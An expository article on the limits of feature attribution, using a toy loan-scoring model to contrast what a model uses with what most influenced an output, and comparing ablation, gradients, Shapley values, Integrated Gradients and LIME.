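# What a model uses and what influenced its output most: the limits of feature attribution

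## Two questions to ask of a model's decision

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes one output, such as a credit score, and gives each input a number for its share in the result. Developers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and firms can turn them into charts or lists of reasons for the people the model has scored. Such a chart is not a list of everything the model uses, though it is easily mistaken for one, and a single loan decision can show the difference.

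Suppose a lender approves an application based on a model's score. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's postcode at all, since a postcode can carry information about race or wealth that the lender should not act on. The applicant wants to know what mattered most. Both could ask "what went into this decision?", and the lender could by mistake give either of them the answer meant for the other.

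### Terms

A model here is a fixed rule that turns input values into an output. Each input value is a feature, such as an applicant's income, one pixel of an image or one word of a text. The output may be a number or a verdict. The lender's model outputs a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off to reach a decision. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), writes the rule as f, the input as x and the output as f(x). It puts the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

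"By how much" needs a point of comparison. An income of £40,000 helps an application when compared with no income, and hurts it when compared with £90,000. The input used for comparison is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates as a row of zeros, the population average, and an example from the training data. Most methods of the kind they survey then divide up the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline.

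The choice of baseline can change which factor mattered most. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which deals with the reasons a bank gives for declining an application, describes a case where the leading factor changes with the credit profiles the applicant is compared with, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. So nobody can tell an applicant what mattered most without first deciding whom to compare the applicant with. The auditor's question, whether changing the postcode can ever alter the output, doesn't depend on a baseline.

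Explanations also differ in scope. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, separates local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which describe how features affect a model's predictions on average. Giving the applicant a local explanation and the auditor a global one doesn't quite work, because many global methods also produce rankings. One common technique shuffles a single column of the data, so that each person gets someone else's value for that feature, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend. Shuffling sex barely affects its accuracy, shuffling age reduces it somewhat, and shuffling the number of prior arrests reduces it a good deal more. An auditor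 who asked whether the model uses sex would learn only that shuffling it barely affects accuracy, which could mean a small effect on everyone, a large effect on a few people, or noise.

An *account of use* is meant to list every feature whose value can change the model's output, so a single missing feature makes it wrong. It doesn't rank the features or give the size of their effects. An *account of influence* is a ranked or shortened list of the features that most affected an output, with the size and direction of each effect. Either kind of account can be local or global. The auditor needs an account of use, while the applicant is asking for an account of influence.

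An account of what a model uses should be complete, while an account of what influenced its output most is largely meant to be selective. A model may combine hundreds of factors through thresholds and interactions, so anyone explaining it will probably settle for what *Explainability* calls "a partial explanation of the most influential factors". The same chapter warns that several partial explanations of one prediction can all be correct. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) connects this habit to ordinary human explanation, in which people pick one or two causes out of many and nobody expects the full set. Explanation software often selects features by the weight they carried in the output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, and points out that some methods penalise the number of features they select, which guarantees a shorter list.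 A feature may be missing from such a list because of the penalty rather than because of anything in the model.

People want explanations of single decisions and of whole models. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, experts who looked at a rejected loan application preferred explanations of the single decision and found those of the whole model uninformative. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) recounts interviews by Hoffman and colleagues with a wider range of people, who needed both. Those interviewees also took on the viewpoint of someone else's job at different times. The same person may well think as an auditor one day and as an applicant another, which makes it easier to lose track of which question is being asked.

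### A loan model small enough to read

The lender's model takes six inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1.

| Input | Meaning of 1 | The applicant | The baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, income | earns more than a set amount | 1 | 0 |
| S, savings | has savings | 1 | 0 |
| G, guarantor | has someone who will guarantee the loan | 1 | 0 |
| P, postcode | lives in one of a listed group of postcodes | 1 | 0 |
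| R, fraud flag | a fraud check raised a warning | 0 | 0 |
| V, form version | filled in the newer application form | 1 | 0 |

The score is

50I + 20 max(S, G) + 10P − 20PI − 60R

and the lender approves any application that scores at least 50. The term max(S, G) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 if the applicant has savings, a guarantor or both. For the applicant in the table the sum is 50 + 20 + 10 − 20 − 0 = 60, and the lender approves the loan. The baseline is all zeros and scores 0.

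A good income adds 50 points. Having savings or a guarantor adds 20, and having both adds no more than having one. A fraud flag takes away 60, which is enough to reject any application, since the best possible score without it is 70. Everyone in the listed postcodes gets 10 points, but those who also have a good income lose 20, so living there raises low earners' scores by 10 and lowers high earners' scores by 10. The form version does not affect the score.

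So, to answer the auditor's question, the model uses five of its six inputs, including postcode. The fraud flag counts as used even though this applicant has none, and savings and the guarantor both count even though this applicant would have scored 60 with either one alone. Postcode can change the decision. A high earner with no savings, guarantor or fraud flag scores 50 outside the listed postcodes and gets the loan, but inside them the score is 40 and the lender declines the application. A low earner gains 10 points from the same postcodes, but this never leads to a loan, because nobody without a good income can score more than 30. An auditor would surely want to know that too, but a list of the inputs in use doesn't include it.

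It is less clear what to tell the applicant, even when we know the whole formula. The largest single term is the 50 points for income. But how much credit should savings get, when the guarantor would have given the applicant the same 20 points without them? The 20-point deduction applies only when a good income and a listed postcode occur together, so should it count against the postcode, the income, or half against each? The formula determines the score of every possible applicant but doesn't settle these questions. An attribution method is, among other things, a rule for dividing the points in such cases.

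### Models that nobody can read

Some working models are nearly as simple as this one. *Explainability* describes a scorecard for predicting reoffending that researchers trained on the same data as the commercial tools and that is similarly accurate. It uses three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour. The chapter applies it to a 26-year-old white woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour. She scores one point, which is below the threshold for predicting another arrest. Anyone with the scorecard can see both what it uses and what influenced this prediction most. Sex and race play no part, and the prediction is low mainly because she is over 24 and has fewer than five prior arrests.

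Credit scoring has a similar tradition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, and gave interpretability as a reason. He also argues that a person should be able to take in the whole of a transparent model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A weighted sum with enough terms fails that test, and so does a deep enough decision tree. Neural networks fall much further short, because one prediction can take millions of multiplications. *Methods Overview* concludes that people have no chance of following the exact route from input to output.

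Banks and insurers appear to have reached a similar view. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants in the late-2025 discussions said the traditional emphasis on understanding how inputs map to outputs was not tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex AI models. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing and monitoring outcomes. These firms would have to do the explaining, so their opinion deserves somewhat less weight, but the scale of the computation in large models supports it.

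When people can't read a model's formula, they have to probe the model from outside or estimate what happens inside it, and they can no longer answer both questions from the same source. An auditor might train a simple model to imitate the complicated one and then read the imitation. *Explainability* warns that an imitation of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, could use sex even if COMPAS does not. The applicant will most likely get a chart from an attribution method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, both describe what influenced the output.

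A Massachusetts lending case suggests how far the reasons people receive can differ from the inputs a model uses. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company denies the allegations, which the office sets out in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the average default rate of the applicant's college, and the company's models also used school rank and type of degree. When employees declined an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of that menu omitted some of these educational variables. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Later the company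 had a model generate the reasons, and when it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the application was declined "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

The refinancing model was, at least at first, a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen, so somebody at the company could presumably have read it. The fault was in the menu of reasons for the letters, and this part of the case involved no attribution method. Still, anyone who tried to infer the model's inputs from the letters could easily have missed that the applicant's college counted.

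People do try to work back in something like this way. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on six features from a standard set of credit data and presented it to lay people as a system that scores requests for a higher card limit. One group of 54 saw an applicant's profile, a SHAP chart for that applicant's score and a short note on what the chart conveys. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". On the four questions the chart could answer, such as which two factors had the biggest impact on the score, they were right 67.6% of the time. On the six it could not answer, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time. Some of those six were about the model as a whole, such as whether a given feature was the most important for all applicants.

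None of the questions were about whether the model used a feature at all, so the result is only indirect evidence about the auditor's mistake. It does suggest that people who can read an attribution chart correctly will also infer things from it that it does not show. Xuan and colleagues had earlier interviewed nine people about the same kind of chart. One of them found that the ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for a single applicant and called this "very confusing".

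## What it means for a model to use a feature

A list of the features the lender's model uses includes savings, even though the applicant described earlier, who also has a guarantor, would have scored the same without them. But people often mean something narrower or looser by "uses", and a list that is correct in one sense can be wrong in another.

### Five senses of the word

The table applies five senses of "use" to the loan model. In one column the output is the score, and in the other it is the decision to approve or decline.

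| Sense of "use" | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The lender supplies the feature to the model | I, S, G, P, R, V | I, S, G, P, R, V |
| The output depends on it for some possible input | I, S, G, P, R | I, S, G, P, R |
| The output depends on it for inputs that occur in practice (here, if every applicant has a guarantor) | I, P, R | I, R |
| The output depends on it at this applicant's input | I, P, R | I, R |
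| It is relevant to this applicant's result | I, S, G, P, R | I, S, G, R |

A lender can give a model a feature that has no effect on the output, as this one does with the form version. An account of which features the model uses should leave it out, but a regulator might still object to the lender collecting it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites the European rule that organisations should limit personal data to what their purpose requires, and collecting such a feature is hard to justify under that rule.

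In an account of what a model uses, "uses" means "functionally depends on". A model depends on a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature get different outputs. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, write this condition as f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y), where x₁ and x₂ are two values of the feature and y is all the other inputs, held fixed. One such pair is enough to show dependence, however rare such inputs are. For example, the loan model depends on postcode because changing only the postcode changes the decision for the high earner with no savings, guarantor or fraud flag.

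Rarity does matter to someone who wants to know what happens in practice. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from people with a guarantor. Then max(S, G) is always 1, and savings never affect a score. Postcode still moves every score by 10 points but no longer changes any decision, since a high earner without a fraud flag now scores at least 60. A list of the features that matter in practice could therefore go out of date when the lender drops its guarantor rule, even though the formula stays the same.

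When features are correlated, comparing only real applicants can also fail to show which ones the model uses. If the form recorded income in both pounds and euros, no two real applicants would differ in just one of those figures, so comparing them could never show that the model uses either.

The applicant may care only about their own case. Without the good income their score falls from 60 to 30, and with a fraud flag it falls to 0, so either change would lose them the loan. Outside the listed postcodes they would score 70 and still get the loan. Removing the savings or the guarantor alone leaves the score at 60, but removing both lowers it to 40, which isn't enough. So a test that changes one feature at a time would show no effect from savings or the guarantor on this applicant's loan, even though the loan depends on having at least one of them.

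### What fixes a single decision

Relevance can be defined to account for features that back each other up in this way, using minimal sufficient sets. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines these sets for a single decision. A set of features is sufficient if every possible input that shares the applicant's values for those features gets the same decision. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and necessary if it belongs to all of them.

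Take the applicant's income, savings and fraud flag, with I = 1, S = 1 and R = 0. The score is then 50 + 20 + 10P − 20P, or 70 − 10P, which is at least 60 whatever the postcode, guarantor and form version. Those three values guarantee approval, and none of them can go:

- If income could vary, an applicant without a good income would score at most 30.
- If the fraud flag could vary, an applicant with one would score at most 10.
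- If savings could vary, an applicant in a listed postcode with neither savings nor a guarantor would score 40.

So {I, S, R} is a minimal sufficient set, and by the same argument so is {I, G, R}. Of the 64 possible sets of features, 12 are sufficient, and the other ten are not minimal because each contains at least one of these two.

Income and the fraud flag are in both sets, so they are necessary. This approval depends on the absence of a fraud warning, even though few people would give that as a reason for getting a loan. Savings and the guarantor are relevant but not necessary. Postcode is in neither set, so it is irrelevant to this approval.

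That finding does not extend to every applicant. The applicant with a good income and no savings, guarantor or fraud flag is again an example. Outside the listed postcodes, the lender approves this applicant's loan at exactly 50, and the only minimal sufficient set is {I, P, R}. Inside them, the lender declines it at 40, and the only minimal sufficient set is {S, G, P}, because having no savings, no guarantor and a listed postcode guarantees a refusal at any income. An auditor who saw only the relevant features for the original applicant would wrongly conclude that the lender does not use the postcode.

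Collecting the relevant features for every possible decision recovers the full list of features that can change a decision. If changing one feature alone would reverse a decision, fixing all the others can't guarantee that decision, so every sufficient set must include the feature. If changing a feature never reverses any decision, a sufficient set that contains it stays sufficient without it, so the feature can't be in a minimal sufficient set. Covering every possible decision is difficult, however, and even a thousand decisions may leave a feature out.

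Which features are relevant also depends on which output has to stay the same. Guaranteeing this applicant's exact score of 60, rather than just the approval, also requires the postcode, because the score would be 70 without it. An auditor who sees only decisions has less information than one who sees scores.

### Use through a proxy

The auditor worries that postcodes stand in for race or wealth, which the model doesn't receive. Datta and colleagues start from a similar worry about the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using shopping histories to predict which customers were pregnant and marketing baby items to them. They say a program makes proxy use of a protected attribute if an intermediate result that it computes is strongly associated with the attribute and can change the program's output.

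A feature is a stand-in for race only if it is associated with race and also influences the score. Suppose the newer application form went mainly to branches in white neighbourhoods. The form version would then carry information about race, but it would not be a stand-in because it would not change any score. A neural network can likewise contain information about a trait without that information affecting its output. A fraud warning could cause any application to be rejected, but it would not be a stand-in for race if warnings were equally common in every racial group. Postcode meets both conditions if the listed postcodes closely match the places where one group lives.

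The association has to hold for the result the program computes; it isn't enough for the raw data to contain the information. Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer whose records could reveal pregnancy, but which picks customers who bought one product associated with pregnancy and another associated with its absence. This selection isn't correlated with pregnancy, and counting it as use would rule out almost anything a firm might do with detailed records. They also imagine a retailer that selects customers whose purchases point to pregnancy and then, as cover, sends the same adverts to non-pregnant customers who never look at adverts. Who gets an advert is now uncorrelated with pregnancy, so checking only the outputs would miss that a step predicting pregnancy still helps decide who gets one.

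In practice few proxies are perfect, so Datta and colleagues measure both conditions on scales from 0 to 1. Association is the normalised mutual information between the intermediate result X and the protected attribute Z,

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The scale is stricter than it looks. Two yes-or-no quantities, each split evenly, that agree in 90% of cases score only about 0.36.

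Influence is the chance that the output changes when one random person's intermediate result replaces another's. In the loan model, suppose one applicant in ten has a good income and no savings, guarantor or fraud flag. Suppose also that a fifth of all applicants live in the listed postcodes, whatever their finances. Swapping in another random applicant's postcode changes its value 32% of the time and matters to the decision for one applicant in ten, so the influence is 0.032. Datta and colleagues call a proxy relatively strong when it measures 0.1 on both scales. By that standard this proxy looks minor, even though it is decisive for any applicant refused because of it. Adding a threshold makes the definition depend partly on how much influence a feature has, so it can exclude features with small effects.

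Removing a suspect feature may not stop a model from using a proxy. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records to predict whether a person's income was high, leaving out marital status. The tree contained a strong proxy for it, relationship status, which gave practically the same information in finer detail. When they removed that feature too and retrained, the new tree contained another proxy, a condition that combined age of 31 or under, one value of sex and a limit on capital losses. A list of the new tree's features would show age, sex and capital losses, but not that together they stood in for marital status.

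Whether a proxy is acceptable is a separate judgement. Datta and colleagues applied the same method to a model that predicted which students' grades were likely to suffer, and found that short study time was a proxy for alcohol use. They thought this proxy could be acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades.

Proxy use raises a deeper difficulty, which doesn't arise for the features a model receives. Functional dependence is defined by a model's inputs and outputs, regardless of how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that proxy use can't be defined this way if the definition must meet four natural requirements: using the attribute itself counts; replacing the attribute with something that predicts it perfectly still counts; adding or removing an input with no effect makes no difference; and inputs that are independent of the attribute never count.

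A small example shows the conflict. Let Z be the protected attribute and Y a coin toss, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let U be 1 when Y and Z differ and 0 when they match. A program that outputs whether Y and Z differ clearly uses Z. But Z can be worked out from U and Y, so the program can take those two as its inputs and compute Z itself. Its output then always equals U, so Y has no effect and can be removed, leaving a program that simply outputs U. Because Y is a coin toss, U is independent of Z, so by one requirement this program cannot be using Z, but by the others it still is. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use by the steps written in the program, and accept that two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they use a proxy.

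### Features that help without predicting anything

A model can depend on a feature, called a suppressor variable, that has no relation to what its developers want it to predict. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-feature example that goes back to 2014 work by Haufe and others. The target is either +1 or −1. The feature x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. If the noise is also +1 or −1, independently of the target, there are four equally likely cases.

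| Target | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

x₂ alone predicts the target no better than chance, since it is +1 half the time for either target. x₁ alone gives the answer when it is 2 or −2, but both targets are equally likely when it is 0, so it can be right 75% of the time. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives the right answer every time. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a suppressor in general as a feature that is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it given another feature. In this example, x₂ determines the target when x₁ is 0.

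The weight on a suppressor can be large. Wilming and colleagues also consider the case where both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model then gives x₂ −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the uninformative x₂ gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative x₁, with the opposite sign.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, though, so a good model would take age into account to correct the reading. They think such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature" at all. In the four-case example, the prediction always equals the target, so it is as unrelated to x₂ as the target is. Changing the noise in the world would not change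 the prediction either, because x₁ would change by the same amount and the subtraction would cancel it out.

All of that is correct, but it concerns changes in the world. Functional dependence is about how the prediction changes when the record does. If somebody mistypes x₂ while x₁ stays at 0, the prediction reverses. The model uses x₂ in this sense, so leaving it off the list would be an error. The list doesn't show why the model uses a feature, however. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as gender may only be removing variation related to it from other features. An auditor would still want to know that two people with otherwise identical records get different scores, and would then have to find out what role the attribute plays in the model.

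Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should call a feature important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both fail that test on suppressors. The test makes sense for a scientist who hopes to learn about a disease from a model, but an auditor who applied it would exclude features that the model does depend on. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concedes that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

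### Proving that a list is complete

One pair of inputs can prove that a model uses a feature, but proving that it doesn't is much harder because the claim covers every possible input. A list of the features a model uses is complete only if that claim is true of every feature left out.

An auditor could check every possible application to the loan model. Its six yes-or-no inputs allow 64 applications, which form 32 pairs that differ only in postcode. The two applications get different scores in all 32 pairs, but different decisions in only two. With 30 inputs, the auditor would have to check about 537 million pairs for each feature.

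The alternative is to sample. Suppose an auditor has only past applications to look at, and the fraud check flags 1% of them. The chance that n random applications include no flag is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the auditor needs about 300 applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. That may not be enough, because some flagged applicants would have been turned down anyway. If half of them would otherwise have got the loan, the auditor needs about 600 applications for the same chance of seeing a case where the flag changed the decision.

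The audit is easier if the auditor can run the model on invented applications. Setting the fraud flag by hand on any approved application shows its effect at once. The postcode is harder to catch if the auditor sees only decisions, because it matters only when an applicant has a good income and no savings, guarantor or flag. If 1% of applicants fit that description, catching it by switching the postcode on random applicants again takes about 300 tries. If none of those tries changes a decision, the postcode is unlikely to decide more than about 1% of cases, but the model may still use it.

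The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concerns attribution scores, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also work out how many queries are needed for a guarantee when features vary continuously. They ask whether the output stays at exactly 0 as a feature rises from its present value by up to δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. They assume the model is smooth, in the sense that its output never changes by more than L times the change in the input.

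That assumption gives random queries something to hit. If the output reaches ε at some point, it can't get back to 0 within a distance of ε/L on either side. There must be a stretch of width 2ε/L where the output is above 0, and a random query in a range of length δ lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). Theorem 5.1 in the paper follows: n random queries detect the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

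and never raise a false alarm, because a model whose output stays at 0 can't produce a positive reading.

For one feature, with L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a better than 90% chance of detection. With ten features that can all vary together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a detection rate above 90% then takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, though the formula gives about 22,000. Twenty features would take about 210 million. Testing ten features one at a time would take only 50 queries, but it would miss any effect that appears only when two features change together, as with savings and the guarantor.

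Even these figures may be too low. The proof assumes the sensitive region lies wholly inside the range searched, and with ten features, a region in the corner of that range could be about a thousand times harder to hit. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen. Without the smoothness assumption, there is no bound on that number, because an effect could occupy an arbitrarily narrow range. The lender's cut-off breaks this assumption because the decision jumps from decline to approve. The guarantee also covers only small changes around one input.

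With access to the model itself, an auditor can use formal verification, which relies on proof instead of sampling. For example, the auditor can encode two copies of the model, give them the same inputs except for the feature in question, and have a solver look for values that make the outputs differ. If the solver finds such values, they give a pair of inputs that proves the model uses the feature. If it proves that none exist, the model doesn't use the feature on any possible input. This proof covers only the model as encoded, so it doesn't account for any changes the lender's software makes to the data first. It also doesn't show whether the model uses proxies for the feature.

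Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe using similar solvers to find minimal sufficient sets. They work through a decision tree with four yes-or-no features by hand, checking all 16 sets of features against the full table of outputs. The input they chose has only one minimal sufficient set, which leaves out one of the four features. They acknowledge that the computation is a drawback of the approach.

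Vidal and Ferry say much the same of exact methods in general. Many of the problems are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. They stress that the problems aren't hopeless in practice, and cite tests in which leading solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards, partly through better hardware. Scale is still the main limit, and a certified list for a large neural network is probably not feasible for now.

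It is easier to prove that a model doesn't use a feature when the model is simple enough to read. A feature that appears nowhere in a formula or a decision tree can't affect the output, which is how anyone can tell that the loan model doesn't use the form version. A feature that does appear may still have no effect, because a tree can test it and then give the same answer on both branches. The difficulty is in training such a model. With p features there are 2ᵖ possible subsets, and Vidal and Ferry note that finding the best small subset is NP-hard, even for a weighted sum. They also observe that many different models often reach almost the same accuracy, in which case a lender could pick a readable one and lose little accuracy.

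A readable model can also be searched for proxies. The method of Datta and colleagues measures the association and influence of every expression in the program, and they prove that it misses none above the chosen thresholds. To test it, they inserted a small tree that predicted students' alcohol use into random positions in a larger tree that predicted grades, and the method found it every time. The number of expressions to check grows linearly with model size for some types of model but exponentially for others, including logistic regression, the weighted-sum method that FICO used. The search needs data on the protected attribute, which a lender may not have. It can also miss a group of expressions that each have little influence but together have a lot.

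## What attribution scores measure

Few lenders can prove what their model uses, so most people who ask what went into a decision get attribution scores. Different methods can give the same applicant quite different scores. *Explaining by Removing* traces the differences between 26 explanation methods to three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the effects.

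The loan model, 50I + 20 max(S, G) + 10P − 20PI − 60R, is small enough that we can work out the attribution scores by hand. The applicant has a 1 for every input except the fraud flag, and the model outputs 60 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline. We know that the model uses every input except the form version, V, so we can check whether each method identifies the inputs the model uses.

### Changing one feature at a time

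Single-feature ablation replaces one value with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

For the applicant, income gets an attribution of 30. Savings and the guarantor get 0 each because either can replace the other. Postcode gets −10 because the applicant's score would rise to 70 without it. The fraud flag gets 0 because neither the applicant nor the baseline has one, and the form version also gets 0.

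Each number measures how much one item on the applicant's form contributed, given everything else on the form. The method doesn't require these numbers to add up to the whole difference, and here they total 20 rather than 60.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output as one feature rises slightly from its present value. It needs a formula that also works between 0 and 1, and max(S, G) has a kink wherever S and G are equal. The expression S + G − SG agrees with it on all four combinations of 0 and 1 and is smooth, so we can use that instead. The slopes for the applicant are then:

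- income: 50 − 20P = 30
- savings: 20(1 − G) = 0
- guarantor: 20(1 − S) = 0
- postcode: 10 − 20I = −10
- fraud flag: −60
- form version: 0

The gradient detects the fraud flag because it measures how the score would change if the flag rose, and it uses no baseline. But its values depend partly on how we extend the formula to inputs between 0 and 1. Writing 50I² instead of 50I would leave every applicant's score the same but raise the gradient for income from 30 to 80.

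A gradient can also be 0 for a feature that accounts for the entire change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0 and x is the only feature.

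### Dividing up the whole difference

The Shapley value began in game theory, as a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. Let v(C) be the output when the features in a set C have the applicant's values and the others have been removed, which for now means that they have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

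φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (d − |C| − 1)! / d!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i. So the formula amounts to a procedure: start from the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, note how much the output changes at each step, and average over every order.

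Six features have 720 orders, but in the loan model only two pairs of features affect each other.

- Income adds 50 if it comes before postcode, and 50 − 20 = 30 if it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so income gets 40.
- Savings add 20 if they come before the guarantor and 0 if they come after, so they get 10. The guarantor gets 10 too.
- Postcode adds 10 before income and takes away 10 after it, so it gets 0.
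- The fraud flag has the same value for the applicant and the baseline, so it gets 0.
- The form version never changes the output, so it gets 0.

The total must be 40 + 10 + 10 = 60, because the steps lead from 0 to 60 in every order. We say that attribution scores obey the sum rule if they always add up to the output minus the baseline output.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they obey the sum rule, they give 0 to any feature missing from the input, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves that feature's contribution in every combination. They also asked people to divide the output of a function that returns the largest of its inputs. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0, the participants gave shares of 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. This gives some support for splitting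 the 20 points between savings and guarantor. However, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, object that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people took part or what instructions they had.

The exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software has to sample orders of the features or use the structure of a particular kind of model, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees.

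Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the orders altogether. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, changing all the features at once, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the loan example, every feature that differs from the baseline equals α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient for income there is 50 − 20α, which averages 40. The gradients for savings and the guarantor are both 20(1 − α), which averages 10. The gradient for postcode is 10 − 20α, which falls from 10 to −10 and averages 0. The gradient for the fraud flag is −60 all along the line, but the method multiplies it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0. The scores again add up to 60.

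The two methods agree here but not always. For min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their practical argument for the straight line is that it takes only 20 to 300 calls to the network, while adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in a single order, would take 10,000.

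### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME works by imitation. As Lundberg and Lee set it out, LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum g to the results. It picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared error of the imitation, π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the attribution scores.

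The result depends on how quickly π falls off. Suppose there is no penalty and each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by w. This is the same as keeping each feature with probability p = 1/(1 + w), and the best straight-line substitute for a product such as PI is then pP + pI − p². Substituting this into the loan formula gives scores of 50 − 20p for income, 20 − 20p each for savings and guarantor, and 10 − 20p for postcode. If all copies count equally (w = 1), the scores are 40, 10, 10 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. If only the closest copies count (w near 0), they are 30, 0, 0 and −10, the same as single-feature ablation. Whether the postcode appears in the explanation therefore depends on a setting that an applicant would never hear about.

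LIME's scores don't necessarily satisfy the sum rule either. With w = 1/3, the fitted sum, including its constant term, is 62.5 for an applicant whose actual score is 60. Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which the fit reproduces the Shapley values exactly, and their method, Kernel SHAP, uses those weights to estimate the values.

### The scores side by side

| Feature | Ablation | Gradient | Shapley | Integrated Gradients | LIME (w = 1/3) |
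|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Postcode | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Fraud flag | 0 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method gives 0 to at least one feature that the model uses, but they don't all miss the same ones. Ablation misses savings, guarantor and fraud flag, the gradient misses savings and guarantor, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients miss postcode and fraud flag. Postcode, fraud flag and form version all have a Shapley value of 0, for different reasons. Postcode has two effects that cancel, fraud flag has a large effect that doesn't show up in this comparison, and form version has no effect at all.

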